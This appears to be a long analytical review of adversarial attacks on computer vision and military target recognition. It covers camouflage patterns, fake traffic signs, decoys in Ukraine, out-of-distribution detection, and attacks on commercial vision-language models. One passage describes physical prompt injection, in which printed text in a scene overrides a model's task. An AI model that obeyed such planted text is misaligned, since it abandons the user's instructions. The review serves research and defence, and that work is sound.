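A *patch* covers part of an object, so it can't be seen from some directions. *Whole-surface camouflage* covers all of a person's clothing or a vehicle's bodywork. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on simulated people using YOLOv5, one of a popular family of fast detectors. A patch from 2019 hid 12.6% of the people, about the same as a random camouflage pattern (12.8%). Repeating that patch over all the clothing hid 62.1%. Repeating a 2023 patch raised its rate from 41.2% to 94.6%. The paper's own design hid 97.5%, barely more than the best repeated patch at 97.2%. Most of the gain seems to come from covering more of the body, and the new design's main advantage is that it looks like ordinary camouflage.

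The team also made the design into real clothing. In physical tests around a full circle, it evaded detection more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. This is a strong result, but the main text doesn't give the number of people or video frames behind it. The detailed figures for distance come from simulation, where success fell from 95.9% at 3 metres to 60.8% at 9 metres. Over the same range, misses with random camouflage rose from 16.8% to 32.2%, because the detector overlooks more people at a distance anyway. The optimised pattern's advantage over random camouflage therefore shrank from about 79 percentage points to 29. Nine metres is very close for a surveillance drone, and if the trend continues, the pattern would add little at longer ranges.

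Success rates also depend on what counts as a detection. Testers usually require the detector's box to overlap the person's true box by a set amount, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In *VFACamou*, a study of clothing seen from drones, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) retested an older clothing pattern called AdvTexture on rendered images. It hid 62% of the people from the detector Faster R-CNN when the test required the common 50% overlap, but only 8% when it required 1%. In most of the apparent successes, the detector had still drawn a box that overlapped the person, so an operator would probably have looked there.

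Yan, Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival pattern, which hid about 93% of people at every threshold, so their retests of competitors deserve some caution. In their tests, two other published patterns hid fewer than 4% of people from Faster R-CNN. But the results at the two thresholds come from the same pattern and detector, so an unfair comparison is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

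*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* examined angular patterns in a few fixed colours, similar to the splinter camouflage that some armies have used. When computer-generated people wore the most effective pattern, a detector's average precision was 0.26, compared with 0.70 when they wore an unoptimised pattern in the same colours. The patterns had much less effect as patches on people in ordinary photographs, where the best lowered average precision from 0.45 to 0.39.

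Recolouring the patterns with a different palette largely removed the effect. This could make them much less effective outdoors, where dust, fading and evening light change how a fabric looks. The paper does not claim physical stealth and leaves printing and colour matching to future work. Its results show that the detectors have a weakness, but not that a real uniform could exploit it.

### Patterned cars at 1:24 scale

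A car is a simpler object than a person because it doesn't bend. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, designed a pattern to cover a car's bodywork. In a driving simulator, YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, had an average precision of 90% on the plain car and 2% on the patterned one. The pattern was least effective from ground level, where the score was 12.5%. The researchers attribute this to the parts they left uncovered, such as the tyres, which are strong clues that an object is a car. From 15° upwards, the detector never found the patterned car. The pattern isn't the only reason for the low score from 60°, where the detector scored only 45% on the plain car.

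The team then printed the pattern and put it on 1:24 scale models. They report that it was less effective on the models than in simulation. Lou and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later retested it alongside a newer pattern of their own. They took about 1,200 photographs of each pattern from 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres from a full-size car.

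| Pattern on the model car | Strong light | Normal light | Low light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| The 2025 pattern | 64% | 23% | 82% | 56% |
| The newer pattern | 30% | 18% | 36% | 28% |

The percentages are YOLOv3's average precision, so lower figures mean better concealment. On the model in low light, the detector scored almost as well as it did with no pattern. The newer pattern, from 2025, was much more consistent, but it also lost effectiveness outside the simulator, where it had kept the score at 2% even at night.

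Both sets of tests show that a printed pattern can badly degrade a detector in the real world. They also show that an attack's success rate in simulation poorly predicts its physical success rate, even when the attacker has the exact detector and the camera is close. Testing on a scale model avoids some of the problems of a full-size vehicle, such as mud and long viewing distances.

### Patterns made for a different model

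The model-car experiments tested the patterns on the detector they were designed to fool. An opponent may have to design patterns using a substitute detector. These patterns can still fool the target because networks trained on similar pictures tend to rely on similar features, which is probably also why classifiers with different designs fail on the same unusual scenes.

A pattern made for one detector sometimes works well against others. In simulation, the 2025 car pattern, made for YOLOv3, reduced the average precision of five other detectors from over 90% to between 6% and 28%. Wang, Long and colleagues' clothing pattern was less consistent. A version made for YOLOv8 hid 97% of simulated people from the FCOS detector, but only 63% from the newer YOLO26. A VFACamou pattern made for Faster R-CNN hid 96% of people from the closely related Mask R-CNN, but only 40% from YOLOv3.

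Other patterns rarely fool detectors they weren't designed for. Ma, Wang and colleagues retested a 2019 poster designed to make detectors report a stop sign (*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, 2025). It succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector it was designed for, but between 0.5% and 20.4% of the time on seven others. An attacker without access to the target system can't easily tell whether a pattern will work on it.

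### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Road signs are an unusually good way to test whether attacks transfer to commercial systems, because researchers can rent a car that has such a system and drive it past an altered sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Most later studies still used academic models, and some of their physical tests were modest. For example, *The Outline of Deception* (2025) used signs printed on A4 paper, much smaller than real ones.

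In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test of three published methods for hiding stop signs or speed-limit signs, using four recent car models from popular brands. They generated each pattern using one of two substitute detectors, which gave 30 combinations of method, sign, substitute and car, and made three drives for each combination.

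In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. The other two attacks succeeded in all three runs, and both made the same car miss a stop sign. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when the attacks transferred between academic models. The team had to recreate the attacks because the original code was not public, but the recreations worked about as well as the originals or better on academic models, so poor copying is unlikely to explain the failures.

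Memory is one likely cause. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after it had been visible for as little as one second. They retained it even when the researchers then removed the sign and waited a full minute before driving on. To hide a sign from such a car, a pattern has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it. To create a false sign, a pattern has to work only once. If a pattern succeeds with probability p at each of m moments:

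chance of hiding a sign throughout = pᵐ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If an attack has a 50% chance of fooling the detector at each of five moments, hiding a sign, which must work at all five, succeeds 3% of the time, while creating a false sign, which must work only once, succeeds 97% of the time. A conventional test that averages over video frames would score both attacks at 50%. When Wang, Xie and colleagues applied a fuller version of the formula to two of the hiding methods, assuming an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, average success fell from 57% to 7% for one and from 48% to 5% for the other.

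The formula probably exaggerates the gap because it treats the moments as independent, when a pattern that works at one moment is likely to work at the next. The road tests may also have favoured the cars, because the team drove at 5 miles per hour for safety, which gave each car about seven times as long to recognise the sign as it would have had at 35.

But memory can't explain all of the failed attacks, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the only car that missed any signs had it. Many attacks probably failed because they transferred poorly to an unknown commercial detector. With four cars and three runs per combination, the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

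Attackers have had much more success creating false signs. Ma and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the hiding tests, printed posters 60 centimetres square that resemble artwork or logos. On a sunny afternoon, they drove two commercial cars past the posters, ten times in each arrangement, trying to make one car report a speed limit of 5 km/h and the other a children's crossing. The attacks succeeded in 97% of the runs. In a separate survey of 121 people, 21% thought one of the team's images contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. Most people would therefore not mistake the poster for a sign, although only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life.

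In outdoor tests on an academic detector, the false stop sign poster worked in 85% of video frames in sunshine but 48% at night. Darkness barely affected the false speed limit poster, which worked in 97% of frames. The trials on commercial cars covered only two vehicles in good weather, so their 97% success rate may not hold for other makes or conditions.

This complicates Kwik's argument that producing a specific false target is harder than producing an arbitrary one. That is usually true for a single picture. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) also finds targeted transfer particularly difficult in attacks on commercial vision-language models. But when a system remembers its detections, an attacker has many chances to make it register a false target, while a hidden target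 has to escape detection many times. A surveillance system that keeps an object on its target list after one brief detection would probably have the same bias towards inducement, the error that endangers bystanders.

### Are vision-language models harder to deceive?

Vision-language models are harder to deceive with patterns made for older detectors, but they remain vulnerable to attacks designed for them. Lou and colleagues tested their car pattern, made to deceive YOLOv3, in simulation on two foundation models that can detect objects, GLIP and DINO. The pattern lowered YOLOv3's average precision from 53% to 2%, GLIP's from 94% to 67%, and DINO's from 90% to 74%. GLIP, which learned from text as well as images, lost more precision than DINO, so training on language may not explain why the two models resisted the pattern better than YOLOv3.

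Many vision-language models share a weakness because they get their visual information from an encoder that anyone can download. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) points out that an attacker can prepare a change to an image on a public encoder and use it against any system that contains the same encoder. These attacks can also work on models whose encoders are undisclosed. Jia and colleagues use several public encoders at once to look for small changes that make one picture's embedding resemble another's. They report better results against closed commercial models than earlier methods.

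Newer model versions have not been reliably safer. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), attacks prepared on other models succeeded 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. Step-by-step reasoning did not prevent the errors either. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reran an earlier attack by Jia's group on reasoning versions of three models. It succeeded 51.1% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6, 34.7% on Gemini 3 Flash and 27.7% on GPT-5.4, and the paper's own attack succeeded more often on all three. A model that starts from a misleading embedding may reason from it to a coherent description of the wrong object.

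Altered images can make models misidentify an object completely. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describing an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and one of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. An altered picture of a water bird only moved the descriptions towards something metallic or scissor-like. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often such errors occur. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) cautions that its success rates apply to the models and settings tested, and that a provider's updates can change the results. Developers have also released newer models since most of these experiments.

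All of these attacks on commercial models altered an image file. An opponent who can change only the scene in front of the camera faces the same problems of angle, distance and light as the makers of patterned clothing. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (April 2026) reported that researchers had not yet studied physical attacks on vision-language models systematically. In its experiments, the models were highly vulnerable to deceptive lighting. The high success rates on altered files are therefore good evidence that the models can be deceived, but weak evidence of how often a real object would deceive them.

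### Misleading written labels

Written words are the main exception because they survive printing and photography well. In a *typographic attack*, the attacker places a misleading word in the scene, and the model treats the word as evidence of what the object is. The attacker doesn't need an optimised pattern and may not need to know anything about the model. A person who reads the word will usually still recognise the object.

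According to *QuISE* (2026), researchers showed in 2021 that misleading written labels could override the content of a picture when CLIP classified it. Later work linked these errors to the way CLIP's image encoder mixes written and visual concepts. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) notes that many modern vision-language models use CLIP-trained encoders, so they can inherit the problem.

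*Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark called SCAM, in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%. Text added to images by computer had much the same effect as real handwriting, so digital tests are a better guide to real-world performance for misleading text than for camouflage, where colour and lighting can stop the pattern from working.

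Attackers can also make misleading text blend into a scene. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes SceneTAP, a method that matches the text's font, style and position to its surroundings, and reports that the text still misled models after it was printed and rephotographed. A passer-by might mistake such a label for an ordinary notice.

Text in a picture can also act as an instruction. QuISE describes attacks in which the text replaces the user's task with another one. Besides mislabeling objects, as any classifier can, a system that also follows written instructions might stop looking for them.

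## What happens when an enemy adapts to automatic target recognition?

An army can confuse a recognition system without designing a pattern optimised to fool it. Soldiers can crawl instead of walking, repaint a truck or inflate a plastic tank, and when one trick stops working they can try another. Armies rarely publish test results, so most of the public record consists of officials' recollections, news photographs and expert opinion. Very little of it shows how a recognition system responded.

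### Somersaults, a cardboard box and a fir tree

DARPA once tried to build a robot sensor that would warn a squad of approaching people. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story from *Four Battlegrounds*, a 2023 book by Paul Scharre. Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to supply training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to touch the robot without being detected. Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Scharre that the system detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one carried a fir tree as a screen.

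This account is based on one official's memory of a single day. Root gave no figure for how often the system detected Marines who walked up to it without a disguise, so the disguises may not fully explain why it missed them. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do by 2023, and detectors have improved since then.

Broader training would probably help the system detect a somersaulting Marine, because he is still visible. The box is harder because a photograph of it shows no person, so even a better image classifier might detect only a box. The box's movement was the main clue that somebody was inside.

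### Confidently wrong from a new angle

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article in Defense One, the program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was confident that it was right 90% of the time.

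If those figures are accurate, confidence exceeded accuracy by 65 percentage points, and an operator who relied on the confidence score would have had no warning of the failure. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

The figures come from a spoken remark, and the article cites no test report. Simpson did not give the number of images or explain what counted as a correct answer. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so nobody can tell from this account which change caused the fall. But a fall of this size is believable, given how badly Shaya's radar networks performed at unfamiliar angles.

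Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but the original article describes a trial of an experimental program. The trial involved no enemy, so the account is evidence about ordinary distribution shift and only suggests what an opponent might achieve.

### Maven's accuracy and its speed

Maven is a US military system that combines satellite pictures, radar, infrared and other data, then marks possible targets on a map. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter article that relays Bloomberg's reporting, gives the most widely cited accuracy figures, which date from 2024. In tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, while human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time.

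The human score is a useful baseline because it shows that the task was difficult for trained people too. But the article doesn't give a false-alarm rate, so readers can't work out what share of Maven's alarms were right. The article says that the training data emphasised deserts and that the success rate dropped in other environments, but it gives no figure for snow or any other terrain.

The US military has since moved Maven well beyond the desert. Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book about the project, described its spread to the South China Sea in an interview with The Wire China. The publication reports that all US military commands now use Maven. Newer figures measure Maven's speed. GZERO Media (2026), also drawing on Manson's work, reports that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 a day afterwards.

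A faster system needs a lower error rate to keep the number of daily mistakes constant. If Maven misidentified 2% of its targets, going from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day would raise the daily total from 20 mistakes to 100, and the same reviewers would have a fifth as much time to check each target. In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, but that count doesn't measure how often the software was right. Critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors in that campaign, in which a strike also destroyed a school in Minab.

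### Paint, mannequins and plastic tanks

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence of how armies adapt when they expect to face automatic target recognition, but much less evidence that these adaptations fool the systems.

| Countermeasure | Evidence that forces use it | Evidence that it misleads a learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Striped paint on trucks | Photographs of several vehicles | Expert predictions |
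| Mannequins posed as soldiers | Footage from one Telegram channel | The channel's guess about their purpose |
| Inflatable vehicles and aircraft | Import records | General claims, with no test results |
| Unarmed decoy drones | Widespread use since 2024 | None, though they are hard for radar and experts to tell from armed drones |

In late May 2026, pictures began to circulate of Russian army trucks painted in bold patterns. TWZ's *Russian trucks get dazzle paint to throw off AI enabled drones* describes white zebra stripes or swirling leaf-like shapes painted over the usual dark green. The style imitates the "dazzle" camouflage of the First World War, which made it hard for submarine crews to judge a ship's speed and heading.

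Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", so they no longer resemble the classifier's training images. This would be covariate shift, since the correct label is still one of the labels the system can assign. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy agreed that a pattern missing from the training data would certainly affect a detector's performance.

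Neither of them reported testing a drone's software on a striped truck. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), from Humphreys' own UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, overstated the evidence. It said that experts "confirm" the effect but offered no new measurement.

There are good reasons to doubt that the paint does much. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, points out that the paint doesn't change a truck's heat signature, and Ukrainian drones reportedly carry thermal cameras as well as ordinary ones. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article reposted by Modern Ghana, includes her comments and quotes a Russian blogger who thought the stripes unlikely to affect modern algorithms.

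The effect of stripes also depends on the software's task. The US-made Hornet drone, which Ukraine uses against supply trucks, reportedly lets an operator choose an object that AI may have flagged, then flies into it on its own. Stripes could stop the software from flagging the truck. They might do nothing once an operator has chosen it, and could even help the drone follow it, because a black-and-white truck stands out from the road.

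A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike. This makes battlefield results hard to interpret, because a striped truck may survive because of the software, the operator or the weather.

The evidence from mannequins is weaker still. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reports on footage of dummies in military gear beside roads in occupied territory, posed as the mobile teams that shoot at drones. The Telegram channel that published the footage said they were "likely" an attempt to counter drones that choose their own targets. But GeekWeek's *Manekiny zamiast żołnierzy. Rosjanie znaleźli nowy sposób na ukraińskie drony* (2026), which describes dummies in trenches and dugouts, notes that similar ones had appeared by 2024 and that they can also mislead reconnaissance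 about troop numbers. A mannequin that fools a person watching a video feed is useful even if no AI is involved. The same is true of the artificial trees described in Euromaidan Press' *Russia is building fake trees to hide communications antennas* (2026), which Russian forces use to hide antennas.

*Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reports that Russia has imported about €110 million worth of full-size inflatable decoys of tanks, aircraft, air-defence systems and other weapons, mostly from China. The newest imitate the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles and can deceive radar. The import records are good evidence that Russia considers decoys worth buying, but they can't show how often a drone's software mistakes one for real equipment.

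Maurin, who wrote *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026), served in a command post at Pokrovsk and later founded a company that makes decoys. At the front, a fake radio call drew two Russian soldiers out of a bunker, which showed that deception worked on people. Maurin calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". This admission is more credible because a decoy seller has reason to claim more.

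### When retraining takes longer than repainting

Even if striped paint works at first, Humphreys expects any one design to stop working soon. Ukrainian engineers could retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, Russian crews could then change the pattern, and the cycle would repeat. Game theorists call this a repeated game, because each side chooses its next move after seeing the last one. The outcome depends largely on which side adapts faster.

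Suppose that engineers need 3,000 usable pictures of a new pattern and that drones collect 300 a day. Collection then takes 10 days. If labelling, retraining, testing and installing the new model take another 11, the drones recognise the pattern 21 days after it first appears. Suppose also that the trucks change pattern every 14 days:

- On day 0, the trucks receive pattern A.
- On day 14, they change to pattern B.
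- On day 21, the drones receive a model that recognises pattern A.
- On day 28, the trucks change to pattern C.
- On day 35, the drones receive a model that recognises pattern B.

Every update works as intended, but arrives a week after the pattern has gone. If R is the number of days needed to produce an update and P is the number of days between repaints, then:

share of time the pattern is unfamiliar = R ÷ P, or 100% if R is greater than P

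Now suppose that the classifier finds 90% of trucks in a familiar pattern and 40% of those in an unfamiliar one. Its average detection rate depends on both sides' speed:

| Time between repaints | Updates take 21 days | Updates take 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 40% | 65% |
| 30 days | 55% | 78% |
| 70 days | 75% | 85% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a single accuracy score can't describe a system in this contest. With the same classifier and the same kinds of paint, detection ranges from 40% to 85% depending on the two schedules, but a test on last month's trucks would give 90% in every case.

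Real fleets take time to repaint, so some trucks would still carry pattern A when the update arrived, and the update would still be useful. It's also unclear whether Russia is changing patterns in response to Ukrainian updates. RFE/RL suggests that the swirling design may have developed from the earlier stripes, but both designs surfaced within days of each other, so different crews may just have painted their trucks differently.

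Collecting the examples may be the slowest step. If the software fails to flag striped trucks, it won't save pictures of them for engineers to label, so people have to find them in the footage. Humphreys says a human can easily see through the paint, so the search is tedious but possible. A deceiver can slow the search by painting only a few trucks at a time. An earlier War on the Rocks article, from 2019, predicted that armies would use a similar tactic with signals, adding fake artefacts to their genuine transmissions so that the enemy collects few clean examples.

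Engineers might escape the cycle by training the classifier on computer-generated trucks with thousands of random paint patterns, so that it learns to rely on shape instead of paint. Rainey and colleagues greatly improved their radar networks in roughly this way, by training them on noisy simulations. No public test shows whether the method would work on striped trucks.

Training a classifier to recognize disguised trucks could also raise the number of false alarms. Marijan warns that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. De Cubber gives a similar example, in which a detector trained on military buses starts to report school buses. A classifier that accepts a wider range of vehicles as military will miss fewer disguised trucks, but it will probably also mistake more civilian trucks for military ones, so Russia's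 attempts to hide its trucks could endanger civilians.

### Decoys that retraining can't expose

Retraining helps only if the sensor records a difference between the real object and the fake. Russia's Gerbera and Parodiya decoy drones are made of foam and wood and carry no warhead. According to Maurin, both contain a Luneburg lens, a device that reflects radar strongly back towards its source, so their echo resembles that of an armed Shahed attack drone.

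If an armed drone and an unarmed decoy returned identical radar echoes, the probability that a drone with that echo was armed would equal the armed share of all incoming drones, and no amount of training data could improve on that estimate. AP's *Investigation reveals a Russian factory's plan to mix decoys* reports that unarmed drones made up more than half of those flying at Ukraine and as much as 75% of new output at one factory. It adds that neither electronics experts nor radar could identify the deadly ones.

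A defender who can't tell them apart has to shoot at them all. If every shot hits, the number of interceptors spent for each armed drone destroyed is:

interceptors per armed drone = 1 ÷ share of drones that are armed

A defender that fires one interceptor at every drone uses two per armed drone when half the drones are armed and four when a quarter are. At an illustrative $500,000 per missile, the cost of stopping one armed drone rises from $1 million to $2 million. With Ukraine's Sting interceptor, which costs about $2,500, it rises from $5,000 to $10,000. Maurin attributes Ukraine's development of cheaper interceptors to this cost imbalance. The cheaper interceptors let Ukraine tolerate the classification error without first eliminating it.

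Systems can learn to recognize other decoys more easily. Maurin expects an imitation to work best on first exposure, because engineers can then use confirmed fakes to train the system to label them correctly. But once a system has learned to ignore one kind of decoy, the enemy has a reason to make real equipment look like that decoy.

Mixing real and fake weapons also makes past experience less useful. A Shahed carrying a real air-to-air missile first appeared in late 2025, and Russia has since begun fitting mock-ups of the missile to other Shaheds, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*. Because some of the missiles are real, it is dangerous for pilots to assume that the next one is fake.

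Deceptive tactics will probably spread. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* that deception is becoming a primary task for uncrewed systems in the US Army's new concept of operations.

### Civilian vehicles on a military road

An army under attack from drones may stop using military trucks. Suppose it moves its ammunition in ordinary white delivery vans, on a road that 1,000 such vans use each day. Twenty carry ammunition, and the other 980 carry food, furniture or passengers. Nobody has painted a pattern on the vans or altered an image to fool the classifier, and it can still correctly identify every van as a van.

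The enemy now has to decide which vans to attack, but can't see their cargo. Suppose its engineers train the software to flag vans that drive towards the front at night. This rule catches 16 of the 20 ammunition vans, but it also flags 98 of the other 980, or 10%. Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14%, are correct. The other 98 flagged vans might belong to people delivering food or collecting relatives.

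When an enemy starts using ordinary vans for military purposes, the result is concept shift, as with the school that became a command post. The vans look the same as civilian ones, so better cameras and more pictures of vans won't solve the problem. The attacker needs other evidence, such as a report from an observer who saw soldiers loading the van.

The danger grows if the attacker treats successful strikes as proof that the rule works. Exploding ammunition confirms that a van was a target, but when a van burns without a secondary explosion, the attacker may not find out whether it was one. If engineers leave these unexplained cases out of the next round of training, the software will learn only from its successes.

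Ukraine's strikes on Russian supply lines have hit trucks on roads that civilians also use, according to RFE/RL. Ukrainian drone makers told Military Times that they always leave the final decision to a human operator. One said this was to protect civilians, though the operator, like the recognition software, can't see inside a van.

Some armies may go further and imitate legally protected vehicles. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), Kwik and two other legal scholars imagine a convoy of uncrewed carriers that transmits humanitarian codes and moves like a medical evacuation. The enemy's software classifies the convoy as medical and withholds fire, and the convoy then releases attack drones. The scholars argue that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already prohibits this kind of deliberate deception through its ban on perfidy, which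 forbids armies to kill by abusing an enemy's respect for protected status.

They also point out that the more reliably a system spares vehicles that display medical signals, the more an unscrupulous enemy gains by faking them. An army that has lost soldiers to a fake ambulance may be tempted to set its software to ignore such signals, which would expose the crews and patients of real ambulances to attack.

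## Can a detector tell when an input is unfamiliar?

A classifier can only choose labels from its list, so it needs a separate rule to flag objects that aren't on the list, such as a new type of decoy or a truck that entered service after engineers collected the training images. The rule scores each input and flags those that score below a threshold. Researchers call unfamiliar inputs *out-of-distribution* (OOD) and the rule an *OOD detector*. If the detector were reliable, a weapon could hold fire whenever an input was flagged.

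Current detectors are good at flagging objects that look nothing like the training images. They are much worse at flagging unfamiliar objects that resemble a known class, and a targeting system is likely to encounter many of these.

### Six ways to score an input

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors that engineers can add to an already trained classifier. Most of them use either the classifier's output or its embedding of the picture. In the formulas below, a higher score means a more familiar input.

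The simplest is the *maximum class probability*, which is just the classifier's confidence score:

s(x) = the largest p(c | x) over all classes c

In the earlier tank example, this was 84% both for a picture with raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 and for one with −4, −6 and −7. The *energy score* keeps the overall level that the softmax discards:

s(x) = ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z₁ to z_K are the raw scores for the K classes. The first picture gets 4.17 and the second −3.83, so a threshold of 0 would accept the first and flag the second. This helps only if unfamiliar objects tend to produce low raw scores, and training does nothing to guarantee that.

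The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an embedding lies from the nearest class, allowing for how much the familiar embeddings normally vary:

s(x) = −min over classes c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

In this formula, e(x) is the picture's embedding, μ_c is the average embedding of class c, and Σ is a table of how the embeddings vary around those averages. Suppose the embeddings typically vary by 3 units along one dimension and by 0.5 along another, independently. A picture 3 units from the tank average along the first dimension has a squared distance of 1, but a picture 3 units away along the second has a squared distance of 36, because familiar pictures almost never are that far from the average in that direction.

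A *nearest-neighbour* detector makes no assumption about the shape of each class. It stores the training embeddings and measures the distance to the k-th closest one:

s(x) = −(distance from e(x) to its k-th nearest training embedding)

Engineers can also change the training. In *outlier exposure*, they show the network sample pictures from outside its classes and penalise it for being confident about them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, write the penalty roughly as:

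average of L(f(x), y) over familiar pictures + α × average of L(f(x′), u) over outliers

The target u gives every class the same probability, and α sets how much the outliers count. With three classes, if the network assigns an outlier probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, the penalty is 1.84. An even split gives the minimum penalty, 1.10. After training, low confidence should be a better sign of an unfamiliar object.

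The last approach sets the classifier aside. A *generative model* learns from unlabelled familiar pictures to estimate how probable any picture is, and the detector flags the improbable ones:

s(x) = ln p(x)

### AUROC, FPR95 and a thousand inputs

Researchers usually report two measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it with ties counting as half:

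AUROC = P(familiar score > unfamiliar score) + ½ P(the scores are equal)

If a detector gives three familiar inputs scores of 9, 7 and 4, and two unfamiliar inputs scores of 6 and 2, the familiar input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC covers all thresholds at once, but a working system has to use one. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. FPR stands for "false positive rate", which can mislead because a false positive here is an unfamiliar input that the detector accepts, not a false alarm, which is a familiar input that it flags.

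Suppose that 100 of 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar and the detector has an FPR95 of 60%:

| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Unfamiliar | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The detector lets 60 unfamiliar inputs through, and 45 of its 85 alarms are false. Among the inputs it accepts, 6.6% are unfamiliar, down from 10% before screening. An operator who assumed that every accepted input was familiar would still be wrong roughly once in every 15 accepted inputs.

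As with rare targets, the base rate matters. If only 10 of the 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar, the same detector catches 4 of them and raises about 50 false alarms. Engineers can lower the threshold to reduce false alarms, but then the detector misses more unfamiliar inputs.

### What confidence and distance actually measure

Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to confidence or distance scores will make them reliable. Confidence reflects how far one known label scores above the others, and distance reflects how unusual the embedding is. Neither is the probability that the object belongs to none of the known classes. Training a classifier only on known classes does not require it to learn the features that would set other objects apart.

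In one experiment, a small network learned to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Telling a cat from an aeroplane or a truck doesn't require the details that distinguish cats from dogs. When the researchers tested the network on dogs, the embeddings overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. Using the Mahalanobis distance to tell the dogs from the familiar images gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. In a similar test, a network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

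A detector can also flag familiar pictures as unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several of its classes, so a classifier's confidence is reasonably split among several labels. Li and colleagues found that confidence-based scores distinguished these photographs from pictures of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A military system that reliably recognises both tanks and transporter lorries might make the same error with a photograph of a tank on a lorry.

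The dog experiments probably exaggerate the problem, because a network with two or three classes has learned very little about the world. But the results were also poor for 14 larger networks trained or adapted to recognise ImageNet's thousand classes. Across three collections of unfamiliar images, maximum class probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and the energy score and two related scores averaged more than 60%. The detector in the example above is therefore slightly better than average.

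To estimate how much a better score could improve detection, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of both familiar and unfamiliar images and used its AUROC as an upper limit. A real developer couldn't do this, because the unfamiliar images wouldn't be available in advance. Even for a very large version of DINOv2, this limit was more than 5 percentage points below perfect on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images of objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes.

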